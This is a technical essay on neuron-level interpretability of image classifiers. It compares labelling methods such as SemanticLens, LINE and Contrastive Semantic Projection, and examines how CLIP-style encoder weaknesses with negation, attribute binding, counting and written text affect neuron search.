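Dreyer and colleagues tested SemanticLens with between 5 and 50 concept examples per neuron, using ImageNet class names as labels. On the ResNets, its scores rose steeply up to about 15 examples and levelled off at around 20, but on the VGGs, more examples could make the labels worse. The paper describes this decline inconsistently. According to the main text, it occurs only with maximum pooling, and average pooling keeps the scores fairly stable with two of the encoders. However, a figure caption describes a steady decline from 5 examples onwards for both VGGs.

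Dreyer and colleagues suggest that VGG neurons are harder to interpret, so additional examples make the average vector less distinct. For example, a VGG neuron's top 5 images might all show watermarks, while its top 30 show 15 watermarks and 15 chain-link fences. If the encoder represents a watermark as (1, 0) and a fence as (0, 1), the average of the top 5 is (1, 0), which has a cosine of 1 with "watermark". The average of the top 30 is (0.5, 0.5), and the cosine falls to 0.71. If a ResNet neuron's top 30 images all show watermarks, the average stays distinct, and the extra images help smooth out the backgrounds.

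The random scores in the benchmark fit this account. Random ImageNet labels score 0.16 to 0.20 on the VGGs but only about 0.06 on the ResNets, so the VGG neurons' responses are less concentrated on a few classes. That doesn't prove that unclear neurons cause the decline. A direct test would be to sort the neurons of a single VGG by how similar their concept examples are, and check whether the neurons with the least similar examples lose the most from extra examples.

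CLIP-Dissect doesn't have this problem on the VGGs, where its scores improve with more examples and then level off. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to the weights that SoftWPMI gives to individual images, and they suggest adding weights to SemanticLens too. Until someone tests that on VGGs, a user searching an older or smaller network could compute the embeddings with both 5 and 30 examples and see whether the results agree.

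### Scene classifiers and transformers

The SemanticLens benchmark includes no vision transformers, and all five of its classifiers were trained on ImageNet. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested a wider range of models in 2026, when they compared LINE with three other labelling methods. They didn't include SemanticLens, but one of the three, Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), also crops its images. It then uses one model to caption the crops and a language model to summarise the captions.

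The evaluation covers 100 neurons from each of six models. Two were trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and one, DINOv3, was trained without class labels. The first number in each cell is the AUC in CoSy, which compares the neuron's activations on generated images of the label with those on ordinary photographs. The second is the correlation between the neuron's activations and SigLIP's estimates of how well real photographs fit the label.

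| Model and training images | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | DnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97 / 0.057 | 0.90 / 0.041 | 0.85 / 0.047 | 0.77 / 0.044 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.93 / 0.051 | 0.89 / 0.029 | 0.80 / 0.020 | 0.85 / 0.064 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 / 0.081 | 0.87 / 0.033 | 0.88 / 0.048 | 0.85 / 0.066 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.94 / 0.036 | 0.89 / 0.024 | 0.84 / 0.016 | 0.84 / 0.057 |
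| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.94 / 0.026 | 0.74 / 0.007 | 0.79 / 0.023 | 0.64 / 0.008 |
| DINOv3, its own images | 0.94 / 0.032 | 0.76 / 0.009 | 0.76 / 0.024 | 0.62 / 0.011 |

(The paper prints the correlations in tenths, so its 0.81 for LINE on the ImageNet ResNet-50 is 0.081 here.)

LINE has the highest AUC on every model. The other methods do much worse on the last two models, both transformers, than on the ResNets. DnD's transformer results are unreliable because its published code has a bug that affects transformers, but CLIP-Dissect and INVERT also do worse on them. SemanticLens might also do worse on them, especially since it has to crop more crudely for transformers.

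The correlations are low for every method and model. A correlation of 0.081 means that a straight-line prediction from SigLIP's estimates would account for less than 1 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activations. Part of the reason is that most concepts are rare. If every image either shows a concept or doesn't, the correlation is

correlation = d × √(p × (1 − p))

where p is the share of images that show the concept. The difference between the neuron's average activation on images with and without the concept is d, measured in standard deviations. LINE's labels for the ImageNet ResNet-50 have an average difference of 5.28 in CoSy. If real photographs had the same effect as generated ones, a concept in one image out of a thousand would have a correlation of about 0.17, even with perfect labels. The measured value is about half of that. Errors by SigLIP could explain some of the shortfall,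 and labels that fit real photographs less well than generated ones could explain the rest.

When Zaigrajew and colleagues joined LINE's three best concepts for each neuron with "and", the average correlation over the six models rose from 0.047 to 0.072, while the AUC barely changed. A single concept often covers only part of what a neuron responds to, so the same neuron can be a reasonable result for several queries.

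Cropping looks worse by AUC than by correlation. DnD has the lowest average AUC, and Zaigrajew and colleagues question whether cropping is a sound way to study neurons at all. But DnD has the second-highest average correlation, and by that measure it beats LINE on both scene classifiers. SemanticLens also did well with PACO's object parts. The results so far don't justify giving up cropping, but they are a good reason to run SemanticLens both with and without it.

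### Is activation on generated images a fair test?

LINE chooses the concept whose generated images activate the neuron most, and CoSy gives higher scores to labels whose generated images activate the neuron strongly. This gives LINE an advantage over methods that choose labels differently. The problem would be even worse in the SemanticLens benchmark. A program that tried all the labels on the benchmark's own 40 images and picked the one with the strongest activation would score 1 for every neuron, because the formula sets the strongest label's score to 1.

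Little of LINE's lead comes from using the same generator as the test. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched to a different generator, FLUX, LINE's average AUC was 0.93 instead of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. But LINE optimised the same kind of quantity that the test measures.

A simpler version of LINE takes the best ImageNet class name from the initial list and skips the cycle in which a language model proposes new concepts. Adding the cycle raises the average AUC from 0.90 to 0.95, but the correlation with SigLIP's estimates rises only from 0.045 to 0.047, and it falls on three of the six models. The cycle therefore mostly improves AUC, the score it was designed to improve. CoSy fairly tests whether new images generated from LINE's labels still activate the neuron, but it is a biased way to rank LINE against methods with other aims.

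SemanticLens doesn't have this advantage in its own benchmark because it chooses labels from real photographs and never uses the generated images, so a high score there is more informative. The remaining weakness, as Bouanani and colleagues point out, is that a neuron may respond strongly to the images of many different labels. They therefore add an AUC and a correlation with SigLIP's estimates, and report that their extension of SemanticLens improves on the original.

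Testing labels on real photographs avoids the need for an image generator. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) tested labels for 64 neurons of a scene classifier on pictures from Google Images. A label passed if at least 80 per cent of the pictures found for it activated the neuron, and 32 of the 64 labels passed. For 29 of those 32, the activations were also significantly stronger than on other pictures. For the label "snowy mountain", 95 per cent of the pictures activated the neuron, but so did 53 per cent of the pictures of other things. These labels come from a different method, so the pass rate doesn't carry over to SemanticLens, but the same test would work for a neuron returned by a search.

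Editing photographs gives a closer comparison, because everything except the concept should stay the same. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from photographs that strongly activated a neuron. Removing a volcano reduced one neuron's activation to nearly zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another. The editing model sometimes left the object in place or changed something else, so a person has to check the edited pictures. It also sometimes changed the resolution, which could lower the activation by itself.

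### These scores measure labelling, not search

The scores above all measure how accurately a method labels a given neuron. A method can do well on such a test and still be poor at searching. Suppose 199 of 200 neurons have perfect labels, but the embedding of the last one lies close to almost every query. Its bad label lowers the average score by at most 0.005, but the neuron could come first in hundreds of searches. Subtracting the null vector is meant to prevent this. Conversely, a neuron with a slightly wrong label loses points in a labelling test, even if a search for the right word would still rank it first.

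*Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) comes closer to testing a search. For a word such as "rug", it takes the neurons with that label and keeps the one that matches the word best. It then tests whether that neuron activates more strongly on the right image than on the other candidates. This checks only the top result for a chosen concept, not the rest of the ranking. It also excludes neurons that match the word well but have a different label.

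A neuron that responds too broadly can also do fairly well on such a test. The imagined lettering neuron fires on 90 per cent of watermarked photographs and 17 per cent of others. If it fires equally strongly each time, and the test selects whichever of four photographs activates it most, breaking ties at random, the test will select the one watermarked photograph about 71 per cent of the time. The figure for the imagined watermark neuron would be about 92 per cent, and chance is 25 per cent. Using shop signs and book covers as the wrong answers would separate the two neurons much better.

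A benchmark for search needs neurons whose concepts are already known. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), another comparison of labelling methods, points out that neurons in the final layer have true labels, one for each class, but neurons in the layer before it do not. One could search the 1,000 output neurons of an ImageNet classifier for each of the 1,000 class names and count how often the right neuron comes first. Running the searches with and without subtracting the null vector would show whether the subtraction helps. This test would be easier than a real search because each output neuron has a single clear concept. Someone looking for watermarks wants to search the layers without true labels.

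## Why does the search return neurons that encode something else?

A search for "cat" returns the neurons whose top images lie near the word "cat" in the encoder's space. It can return a neuron that encodes something else for two reasons. The top images may show cats while the neuron responds to something else in them, or the encoder may misplace the images or the word. Comparing the top images with similar ones that don't activate the neuron helps with the first problem. The second requires a different query or a different encoder.

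### Cats in cartons

Bouanani and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on cartons. If cats often sit in the cartons in the probing dataset, a labelling method may call the neuron a cat neuron. Averaging removes only what differs between images, and here the cat recurs almost as reliably as the carton. Cropping doesn't help much when the cat is inside the carton, and the null vector removes only what all prompts share.

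In a hypothetical encoder with one dimension for cartons and one for cats, a photograph of a cat in a carton has the vector (0.6, 0.8), because the cat is more conspicuous, and an empty carton has (1, 0). If 27 of a neuron's 30 images show a cat in a carton and three show an empty carton, the neuron's embedding is their average, (0.64, 0.72). Its cosine is 0.75 with "cat" and 0.66 with "carton", so it is closer to "cat" even though all 30 images show a carton and only 27 show a cat.

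Real encoders mix objects in roughly this way. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) estimated a vector for each object by averaging CLIP's vectors for scenes that contain it, then tried to rebuild the vectors of two-object scenes by adding the vectors of their objects. On synthetic pictures of animals, the sums accounted for 75 per cent of the variation between scenes, or 84 per cent when each object had a separate vector for each position. A random baseline reached 47 and 53 per cent respectively. When they subtracted one object's vector from a scene's vector and added another's, the result usually matched the scene with the new object. This suggests that one could subtract the cat's vector from the carton neuron's embedding.

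The mistake matters more when the classifier has no neuron for the search term, because nothing outranks the false match. ImageNet has several classes of cat, so a classifier trained on it probably has real cat neurons, which would outrank the carton neuron in a search for "cat". One of the sparse autoencoder features that Bouanani and colleagues examined responds to spider webs, and most of its top images also show a spider. Labelling methods that used only the top images called it "spider" or "garden spider", although generated pictures of spiders don't activate it strongly. A search for "spider" could easily return this feature.

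### Similar images that leave the neuron quiet

If a photograph of a cat on a sofa doesn't activate a neuron, a cat alone is not enough to activate it. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced such contrastive examples in a labelling method called FALCON.

FALCON crops the images that activate a neuron most and uses CLIP to search a large collection of web captions for the five closest to each crop. It scores each word in these captions by how well the captions fit the crops. It then looks for contrastive examples, which are images with a below-average activation for this neuron but similar activations for the other neurons in the layer. FALCON finds words for these images too and discards every word that describes both groups.

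One neuron responded to komondors, a breed of dog with a white, corded coat. Its highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37) and "dog" (0.30). Both also described the contrastive examples, so FALCON discarded both words and kept "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded".

Discarding words can remove useful ones. Komondors are dogs, but someone who searches the remaining words for "dog" will no longer find this neuron. Bouanani and colleagues object that a word can be partly relevant, so removing it may leave a worse description. FALCON also covers only some neurons. Kalibhat and colleagues found that fewer than 20 per cent of the neurons in the layers they studied could be explained individually, so they turned to groups of neurons.

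### Contrastive Semantic Projection

In April 2026, Bouanani and colleagues added contrastive examples to SemanticLens. Their method, Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), changes the neuron's embedding instead of deleting words, so it works for searching as well as labelling.

For each of a neuron's top images, CSP considers all the images on which the neuron's activation is below its mean. From these it picks the one whose encoder vector is most similar to that of the top image. For a cat in a carton, this could be a cat on a sofa. Let p be the vector of the top image and n the vector of its contrastive example, both scaled to length 1. The adjusted vector is

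v = p − γ (p · n) n

The product (p · n) n is the part of p that lies along n, and the strength γ, from 0 to 1, determines how much of that part to remove. Nothing changes when γ = 0, and v is at right angles to n when γ = 1.

In the two-dimensional example, the cat in the carton is p = (0.6, 0.8) and a cat on a sofa is n = (0, 1). Their dot product is 0.8, so at full strength v = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0).

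| Strength γ | Adjusted vector | Cosine with "cat" | Cosine with "carton" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0) | 0.00 | 1.00 |

CSP then multiplies each top image's adjusted vector by the neuron's activation on that image and adds up the results. An image with an activation of 12 therefore counts twice as much as one with an activation of 6.

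The score for a label is the dot product of this sum with the label's vector. The sum is longer for neurons with large activations, so the cosine is a better score for searching with CSP.

### When the subtraction removes too much

The example above is unusually tidy because cartons and cats are at right angles. Suppose instead that the directions for cartons and cats are c and f, both of length 1, and that they overlap a little. If p = αc + βf and n = f, the formula gives

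v = αc + (1 − γ)βf − γα(c · f)f

The middle term is what remains of the cat. The last term removes the part of the carton that overlaps with the cat, and it grows with γ. A higher γ therefore removes more of the unwanted concept, but also more of the wanted one.

Bouanani and colleagues call the harmful version of this "over-projection". One sparse autoencoder feature responds to elephants, and SemanticLens labels it correctly. The feature's contrastive examples show other animals from the same habitat, so CSP at full strength removes much of the information that an elephant is an animal. The label becomes "elephant tree", which is a plant. At half strength, the label is "African elephant".

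A three-dimensional example reproduces this mistake. The dimensions represent animals in general, elephants, and trees. "Elephant" and the top image both have the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0), "elephant tree" has (0, 0.8, 0.6), and a contrastive photograph of a zebra has (1, 0, 0). Without CSP, the image has a cosine of 1 with "elephant" and 0.48 with "elephant tree". At full strength, CSP removes the image's animal component and leaves (0, 0.6, 0). The cosines become 0.60 and 0.80, so the image matches the wrong label better. At half strength they are 0.94 and 0.67, and "elephant" is again the better match.

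The same thing can happen to a neuron that responds only to a cat *in* a carton. The neuron doesn't respond to cats elsewhere, so CSP subtracts the cat even though the neuron responds only when one is present. The probing dataset may also lack good contrastive examples. If every spider in it is on a web, CSP has no photograph of a spider without one. Bouanani and colleagues suggest generating such images, and they leave open how best to choose γ.

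### What the experiments with contrastive examples found

The first experiment tested whether contrastive examples help a vision-language model propose labels. For each of 200 sparse autoencoder features, the model saw a grid of nine top images and, in one version, a second grid of nine contrastive examples. It proposed three labels per feature, 600 in all. With contrastive examples, an average of 529 labels were distinct, compared with 390 without them. The correlation between the features' activations and SigLIP's estimates for the labels also rose significantly for all but one of the models, and by over 18 per cent for the best of them.

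The two grids are still useful when a person searches for a concept and so already has a label. If a search for "spider" returns the web feature, seeing spiders without webs among its contrastive examples would show the person that the feature encodes webs, not spiders.

Bouanani and colleagues then tested how well CSP chooses labels, using 200 units from each of two ResNets and two sparse autoencoders trained on the internal values of a CLIP model. The candidates were the names of the classes in ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet. Each score is the average activation on generated images of the chosen label, as a percentage of the unit's highest activation:

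| Units | SemanticLens | CLIP-Dissect | CSP, γ = 0.5 | CSP, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.2 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 34.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 37.4 | 37.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder, Top-K | 50.4 | 53.2 | 57.3 | 57.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder, standard | 29.0 | 33.4 | 32.3 | 34.7 |

At full strength, CSP beats SemanticLens and CLIP-Dissect on all four sets of units. Averaged over these results and others with extra candidate labels, it scores 14 per cent higher than SemanticLens and 6 per cent higher than CLIP-Dissect. The gain on the ResNet-101 is smaller than the standard error of either score, but the gain over SemanticLens, pooled over all the units, is far too large to be due to chance.

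The subtraction seems to matter more than the weighting by activation. On the ResNet-50, the score rises steadily from 28.2 at γ = 0, the same as SemanticLens's score, to 34.4 at γ = 1. The form of the subtraction also matters. Simply subtracting the average vector of the contrastive examples from that of the top images gives 28.4, hardly better than using no contrast.

CSP improves the match with a neuron's strongest activations much more than the match with its full range. The average AUC on generated images rises from 0.81 with SemanticLens to 0.87 with CSP, but the correlation with SigLIP's estimates on real photographs rises only from 0.233 to 0.242. Linear Explanations, a competing method that fits the full range, reaches a correlation of 0.276.

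The results for skin lesions are mixed. Bouanani and colleagues labelled 64 sparse autoencoder features of WhyLesionCLIP and measured the correlation with estimates from another skin-image encoder. When the only labels were eight diagnoses, SemanticLens scored 0.183 and CSP at full strength scored 0.122. After they added labels that GPT-5.2 had proposed from top images and contrastive examples, CSP at half strength scored highest at 0.253, compared with 0.229 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.200 for SemanticLens. The standard errors are about 0.02, so CSP's lead over CLIP-Dissect is uncertain.

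Full strength did badly here because skin photographs look so alike. The average cosine between the top images and the contrastive examples was 0.96. At that similarity, full projection leaves a vector only 0.28 long, and much of what it removes may be useful. But contrast helped with some features. One feature's top images were all close-ups, and several methods labelled it "trichoscopic close-up", after the imaging technique. The contrastive examples used the same technique, and CSP chose "longitudinal nail streaks" instead.

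All these experiments test labelling, so they don't show whether CSP removes false matches from a search or pushes right ones down the ranking.

### Queries with "no" and "and"

CSP can't correct the encoder's errors, because it uses the encoder to choose the contrastive examples and to compare the result with the query. Most of the measurements below are for OpenAI's CLIP. SemanticLens uses MobileCLIP by default, but the two models learn from images and captions in much the same way.

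Negation is the clearest weakness. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports how often CLIP picks the right description of a photograph from four. CLIP succeeds 69.1 per cent of the time when the right description mentions only things that are present, 39.3 per cent when it says that one thing is present and another absent, and 6.8 per cent when it says only that something is absent. Guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

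*Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how CLIP ranks photographs for "a X" and "no X", where X is an everyday object. The two rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94. CLIP does recognise the objects, since for "a X" it scores a photograph with the object above one without it 88 per cent of the time. But for "no X", it scores a photograph without the object above one with it only 11 per cent of the time.

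A search for "fur without spots" is therefore likely to return neurons for spotted fur. It is safer to search for "fur" and "spots" separately, then keep the neurons that score high for the first and low for the second. Alshehri and colleagues did the equivalent for photographs by estimating the probability p that the object is present and ranking by 1 − p. This raised the 11 per cent to 89. For neurons, a low score for "spots" means only that the top images don't resemble spots, not that spots suppress the neuron.

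The word "and" in a search causes a milder problem. Alshehri and colleagues found that CLIP's score for "A and B" behaves much like the average of its scores for A and B. Suppose one neuron scores 0.10 for "ox" and 0 for "watermark", while another scores 0.04 for both. The averages are 0.05 and 0.04, so a search for "ox and watermark" would probably rank the neuron that matches only "ox" first. Searching for each word separately and ranking by the lower of the two scores puts the neuron that matches both words first.

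Negation causes trouble partly because people seldom caption a photograph with what it doesn't show. According to *Not Just What's There* (2026), negation occurs in at most 0.7 per cent of the training captions. Even so, CLIP's text encoder represents it. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear classifier on the values inside the encoder, and it distinguished negated captions from ordinary ones with at least 99 per cent accuracy. When they shifted those values in the direction of negation, the top photograph was right in 54.3 per cent of searches, up from 44.9 per cent. Separate searches are simpler, though, and don't require changing the encoder.

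A larger encoder may not help. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) found that a CLIP model with 632 million parameters did no better than one with 86 million. SigLIP, which many tests of neuron labels rely on, also did no better than the original CLIP.

### Which colour goes with which object?

An encoder can recognise red, blue, a cube and a ball without matching the colours to the right objects. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested CLIP for this in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, using pictures of two objects. Each picture came with a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. On three sets of synthetic pictures, CLIP chose the correct caption 56, 51 and 50 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

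A search for "red cube and blue ball" may therefore return a neuron for blue cubes and red balls. A query with one object and one colour, such as "red cube", has no colours to swap between objects, but a crop that shows several objects can still cause the mix-up.

CLIP's image and text vectors both contain information about which colour belongs to which object. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the colour of a given object from these vectors, and on one set of pictures the classifiers were right 96 per cent of the time for images and 100 per cent for text. The problem is in matching image vectors to text vectors. Image queries might therefore work better than text queries, since they compare images with images. This would need testing, because a trained classifier can pick out details that have little effect on cosine similarity.

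The failure is not inevitable either. Uselis and colleagues trained small encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes, and these learned to match attributes to objects, even in new combinations, when the data was varied enough. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) also concludes that no general theorem rules out such matching for a pair of encoders compared by a single dot product. A future encoder could therefore fix the problem without any change to SemanticLens.

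Averaging the vectors of several objects into one query doesn't solve this problem. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) tested this on scenes of simple shapes. Descriptions of single objects, such as "large red rubber sphere", worked very well on their own, but averaging the vectors of several objects reduced Recall@10 (how often the right images appear among the top ten) from 0.230 with ordinary CLIP to 0.094. Averaging works much better for several examples of one concept than for a list of different objects.

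### Numbers and fine detail

Encoders rarely learn to count from captions. *CountVideoBench* (2026) describes earlier work in which CLIP failed to match images with "a photo of N objects" even for small numbers, and its predicted counts clustered around a few common values. *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting* (2025) found that performance drops further as the number of objects rises. *SITUATE* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which training on carefully filtered and balanced data raised CLIP's accuracy on a counting test from 33 to 76 per cent.

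With an ordinary encoder, "three wheels" will probably return much the same neurons as "wheel". A user who wants a neuron for three wheels should search for "wheel" and then test the results on photographs with one, two, three and four wheels.

There is less evidence about fine textures. Koishigarina and colleagues cite earlier research showing that CLIP's image encoder favours a picture's overall content and often misses finer details. If this applies to textures, neurons for two weaves of cloth could have nearly the same embedding, and a search for "herringbone" would return both. The user can check this by encoding a few photographs of each weave and seeing whether the embedding of "herringbone" is closer to those of the herringbone photographs.

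### Words in the picture and words with two meanings

CLIP also recognizes written words in images, which matters for anyone searching for watermarks. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites an early finding that a handwritten label on an object can make CLIP classify the object as the thing named on the label. It also cites the SCAM benchmark, in which misleading words in photographs reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26 per cent.

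A neuron that responds to any lettering may have several signs that say "taxi" among its top images. The encoder may place the crops of these signs near "taxi", so a search for taxis returns the neuron. Similarly, if a watermark consists of a stock agency's name, its crops may lie closer to that name than to "watermark", so it helps to search for the name as well.

*Dyslexify* (2025) locates and switches off the parts of CLIP's image encoder that pass on written words. This improved accuracy by up to 22 per cent on ImageNet pictures with misleading text, and reduced it by less than 1 per cent on ordinary ones. Encoding the crops again with one of these modified encoders and repeating the search for "taxi" would show whether the match depended on the signs. The ordinary encoder may be better for "watermark", though, because CLIP may recognise watermarks by reading them.

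Some errors come from the query instead. In *From What to How*, Dreyer and colleagues looked for images that CLIP confidently assigned to the wrong ImageNet class, and traced over 220 failures to particular features inside CLIP. Many involved words with two meanings, such as "crane", or compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat". Others involved written words or misleading visual cues. Templates such as "an image of" helped with written words but did less for double meanings. It is better to search for "crane, a wading bird" or "construction crane" than for "crane" alone. Larger CLIP models also did better on these failures, so a larger encoder can be worth trying, although it doesn't help with negation.

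### Why specialised images need a specialised encoder

Dreyer and colleagues call the encoder a "semantic expert" for the classifier's kind of data. An encoder trained on web images lacks that expertise for skin lesions, but it will still produce a ranking for "blue-whitish veil", and the scores don't show that it hasn't learned the term. The relevant differences between embeddings are also small. Even in WhyLesionCLIP's space, the top images and their contrastive examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.96. An encoder that hasn't learned to tell lesions apart might give neurons for quite different medical signs almost the same embedding.

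General vision-language models had similar trouble in the skin-lesion experiment. Bouanani and colleagues switched to GPT-5.2 because the models they had used for everyday photographs tended to propose generic, non-medical labels.

A specialised encoder can have its own weaknesses. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on WhyLesionCLIP's image vectors to recognise melanoma, and found that it treated a reddish background as evidence against melanoma. When they added red to the photographs, its accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent. The classifier could make this mistake only because the vectors carry information about the background colour. If a neuron's top images share a red background, its embedding will include that colour as well as whatever the neuron responds to.

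Specialised training doesn't fix the problem with negation either. Alhamoud and colleagues tested two medical encoders, BioMedCLIP and CONCH, on chest X-rays. When the questions included negation, BioMedCLIP's accuracy dropped by 15.8 per cent and CONCH's by 33.2 per cent. A query such as "lesion with no veil" is therefore as risky as "fur without spots".

A user can test the encoder before searching any neurons. For "blue-whitish veil", this takes a few dozen lesion photographs with a veil and a few dozen similar ones without. The user encodes them, scores each by its similarity to the query, and counts how often a photograph with a veil outscores one without. If the result is close to 50 per cent, the encoder can't detect veils in photographs, and there is little reason to trust it to find a neuron for them. If the result is close to 100 per cent and the search still returns the wrong neuron,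 co-occurrence is a more likely cause, and the user can examine the neuron's contrastive examples next.

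## When does the search miss a concept that the classifier has learned?

A user can often spot a wrong result by looking at the neuron's pictures, but a missed neuron is harder to notice because it sits hundreds or thousands of places down the ranking. The search can miss a neuron even if the encoder makes no mistakes, and one common cause is that it averages each neuron's 30 top images.

### Averaging hides a neuron's second concept

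If a neuron's crops show two unrelated concepts, its embedding points somewhere between them. Let the two concepts have vectors of length 1 at right angles, and let a share p of the crops show the first. The embedding is then (p, 1 − p), and its cosine with the first concept is

p / √(p² + (1 − p)²)

| Crops showing the concept, out of 30 | Cosine with it | Cosine with the other concept |
|---|---|---|
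| 15 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

A neuron split evenly between two concepts still does fairly well in a search for either. But a neuron with three watermarks among its 30 crops scores only 0.11 for "watermark", which makes it hard to distinguish from neurons that have nothing to do with watermarks. Three may still be far more than chance would give. If 50 of the 50,000 probing images have a watermark, 30 images picked at random would include 0.03 watermarked images on average, a hundredth of the number in this neuron's list.

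CLIP contains many mixed neurons. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) studies a 12-layer CLIP transformer as the network to be explained, not as a search tool. The researchers measured each neuron's second-order effect, which is the part of its influence that passes through later attention heads, which move information between tokens, and then directly to CLIP's output. Because that output lies in the space shared with text, they could write the main direction of each effect as a sum of a few text vectors. The texts for a single neuron were often unrelated, such as ships and cars. They used these mixtures to generate pictures that CLIP misclassified, by including things that CLIP associates with the wrong class.

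One direction was enough to approximate each neuron's effect, though that direction could still combine several concepts. CLIP models built on a ResNet require more than one direction per neuron. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, replaced each last-layer neuron's contribution to the output with an approximation and measured how well the model still classified ImageNet photographs. Accuracy fell from 70.7 to 66.9 per cent with one direction per neuron, but only to 69.0 with two and 70.0 with four. A separate direction for each pairing of a neuron with an attention head restored the full 70.7. For example, one neuron responded to butterflies in general, and one of its pairings responded to clothing with butterflies on it. These directions describe what a neuron contributes to CLIP's output, not the average of its top images, but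 they are a reason to doubt that one vector per neuron is enough.

### Measuring clarity and polysemanticity

Dreyer and colleagues propose two measures that can pick out mixed neurons before anyone searches. Clarity is the average cosine between the vectors of a neuron's crops, taken over all pairs:

clarity = average of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all i ≠ j

The average cosine similarity between pairs of crops equals m / (m − 1) × (‖u‖² − 1/m), where m is the number of crops and u is the average of their vectors after scaling each to length 1. With this formula, the program doesn't have to compare all 435 pairs of 30 crops.

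If two concepts are at right angles, a neuron split evenly between them has a clarity of 0.48. The neuron with three watermarks has a clarity of 0.81, because most pairs are between the 27 other crops. Clarity is therefore a poor way to detect the neuron that a search is most likely to miss.

To compute polysemanticity, a clustering algorithm divides the crops into groups of similar ones, and the program adds up the vectors in each group. Dreyer and colleagues use two groups. With s₁ and s₂ as the two sums, the formula reduces to

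polysemanticity = 1 − cos(s₁, s₂)

If the algorithm separates the two concepts correctly, the sums are at right angles and the result is 1, whether the groups have 15 crops each or 3 and 27. But the algorithm finds two groups in any set of crops. The earlier neuron with watermarks on beaches, with the vector (0.8, 0.6), and on streets, with (0.8, −0.6), encodes only watermarks. It still gets a polysemanticity of 0.72 because the groups differ in their backgrounds. Someone therefore has to look at the pictures in each group to tell whether they show different concepts.

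Dreyer and colleagues checked both measures against human judgement in their user study. To test the clarity measure, they asked participants to rate how easily they could see a common theme in a neuron's ten top crops, and to choose the clearer of two sets. To test the polysemanticity measure, they showed participants 20 crops and asked whether they saw no theme, one, two, or three or more. The researchers discarded answers from participants who did poorly on control questions, some of which mixed crops from two neurons. The measures had correlations above 0.74 with the remaining answers, and polysemanticity predicted the number of themes better than clarity did. Participants saw only the top crops, so the study supports the measures as summaries of those crops.

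A possible remedy is to use the same clustering to store one vector per group and rank each neuron by the higher of its two scores. The neuron with three watermarks would then have a cosine of 1 with "watermark" instead of 0.11. The semanticlens package returns a vector for every example, so the user can do this without encoding the examples again. The table for a ResNet-50 grows from 3,840 vectors to 7,680. But each neuron gets two chances to match a query by accident, and an average of three crops keeps more of their backgrounds than an average of 30. Dreyer and colleagues use the groups only to measure polysemanticity, so it is unknown how much the groups would improve a search.

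Someone who is still training the classifier can try to prevent mixed neurons. Dreyer and colleagues trained small classifiers on 26 ImageNet classes with a penalty on large activations. In a ResNet-34, average clarity rose from 0.45 to 0.60 and polysemanticity fell from 0.92 to 0.67. In a VGG-13, clarity rose from 0.42 to 0.52 but polysemanticity stayed at 0.83.

### Concepts below the top 30

Clustering can't recover a concept that appears in none of the 30 crops. For example, a neuron might have an activation of about 10 on one breed of terrier, 7 on watermarks and close to zero on everything else. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs of each class, so all 30 crops can be terriers. A search for "watermark" would then miss the neuron.

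A larger probing dataset can make this worse, because it may contain more terriers. For the skin-lesion classifier, Dreyer and colleagues had only 2,533 test images and used the 20 that activated each neuron most. On average, the twentieth image's activation was more than 40 per cent of the highest. In a set twenty times as large, with the same mix of images, the top 20 would cover a narrower part of the neuron's range.

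A neuron's top images can leave out most of the images it affects. According to *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, each neuron's effect is significant for less than 2 per cent of images. In a set of 50,000, that is up to 1,000 images, and a list of the top 30 would cover 3 per cent of 1,000.

A user can add entries for lower activations, for example by embedding a sample of the images ranked 31 to 1,000. La Rosa and Gilpin similarly label five activation ranges separately. Images from the lower ranges are likely to be more mixed, so averaging them without clustering would often produce a vector that is not close to any particular concept.

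### Neurons that fire when a concept is absent

Some neurons encode the absence of a concept, so their top images don't contain it. The neuron described earlier that fires on grass unless there is a watermark is an example. *What is Missing?* tests how common such neurons are. It defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. Something else has to activate the neuron when the concept is absent, which can be another concept, such as grass, or a constant.

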